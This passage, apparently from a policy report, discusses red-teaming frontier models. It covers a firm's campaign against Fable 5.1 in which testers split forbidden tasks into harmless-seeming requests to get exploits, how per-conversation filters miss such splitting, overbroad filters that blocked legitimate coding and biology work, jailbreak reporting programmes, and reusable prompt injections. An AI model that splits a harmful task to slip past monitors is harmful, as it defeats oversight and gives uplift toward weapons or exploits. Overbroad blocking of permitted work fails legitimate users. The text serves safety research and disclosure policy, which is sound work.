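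Narrow failures can also reveal a gap that no search for universal strings would find. The security firm Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 and sent more than 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak, but reported 11 possible breaks on four tasks. Anthropic judged one of the 11 to be permitted work. In the other ten, testers split a forbidden task into requests that were each defensive or educational. In four of those ten, they obtained an exploit with help from a weaker model.

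Anthropic describes these successes as specific to their tasks and dependent on much manual work. Yet splitting up a task is a general method, even if each use takes fresh effort. A filter that judges one conversation at a time may have nothing to block, because each request is allowed on its own. OpenAI has expanded the context that its monitors consider for high-risk users, which addresses this kind of misuse more directly than blocking a particular prompt would. A red team that dropped narrow failures to search for universal strings could miss the need for such a change.

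Broad repairs also affect legitimate users. Anthropic's new cyber classifier flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Anthropic also launched Fable 5 with a very broad biology filter, then spent several weeks rewriting the filter's rules to allow more legitimate work. The company argues that the alternative was delaying the model by weeks or months. A broad filter can therefore be a useful temporary defence, but a report on its effect on attacks should also cover its effect on harmless requests.

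### How people report universal jailbreaks

Finding a universal jailbreak reduces risk only if the developer hears about it and acts. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that in August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with concrete ways to report one. They draw partly on their own experience of reporting jailbreaks.

To report a jailbreak involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, a researcher has to be admitted to a bounty programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The company grades the report against criteria the researcher can't see, and the researcher can't publish the finding without permission, even after a fix. Anthropic runs a more open, unpaid programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and tell other developers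 whose models have the same weakness.

Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta excluded jailbreaks from any vulnerability programmes they had. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it had been used to get instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply.

Secrecy makes sense before a repair, since a universal jailbreak is the most dangerous kind to publish. But a permanent ban on disclosure makes it hard for outsiders to check whether the repair stopped the mechanism. If the jailbreak also works on another company's models, the ban may prevent the finder from warning that company. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have an arrangement for sharing such information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the participants to publish how much they use it.

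They propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade reports by a common standard, alert every affected developer, and let researchers publish after a limited period. Computer security has had a body of this kind, CERT/CC, since 1988, and a tool called FLARE-AI began routing reports about AI systems to CERT/CC in July 2026. CNAS proposes a similar role for two US government bodies, which would reproduce each jailbreak, try variants, and test it on other companies' models. These tests would measure breadth and transfer, and could show whether a fix works against more than the original wording.

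Anthropic has already promised to inform the US government quickly of significant jailbreaks, share the new safeguards for independent testing, and start work on the most severe cases as soon as it confirms them. OpenAI has a team on call at all hours and is helping to develop a common rating system. A common scale would make the companies' decisions easier to compare, though each company would still have an incentive to rate jailbreaks of its own models as minor.

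### Which premises hold in which domains

For biological and chemical weapons, there is a strong case for giving universal failures more weight. A novice would probably need many correct answers, and the best available attack leaves most of a strong model's accuracy intact. Some published tests measure how broadly an attack works, but others give only a success rate per attempt. Developers already search hard for universal attacks, but specialists have still found some that larger groups missed. More effort should help most on the best-defended systems, provided developers test fixes against new attacks and keep watching for users who split a harmful task into harmless parts.

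In cybersecurity, reusable attacks matter for long campaigns, but one serious exploit can be enough. This domain also has the sample's clearest reporting on how broadly attacks work, so the complaint about publication is weaker here. Moving effort away from narrow failures would be risky, since the breaks of Fable 5.1 came from combining permitted requests.

Other harms vary too much for one answer. For dangerous advice to a single person, the rate of bad replies to ordinary requests matters more than the breadth of a jailbreak. Someone producing fraud messages or propaganda in bulk benefits more from an attack that works every time. The general safety results in the sample don't distinguish these cases, so they provide little basis for deciding how much testing to shift toward universal attacks.

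A prompt injection attacker usually doesn't need many answers, because one action can do the harm. But even an attacker with only one goal may want to reuse the same hidden text against many users' agents, whatever those agents are doing. A table for this risk would therefore need columns for different users' tasks as well as for forbidden behaviours. Without those results, nobody can tell whether tests are missing injections that work across many tasks, or whether moving effort towards them would prevent more harm.
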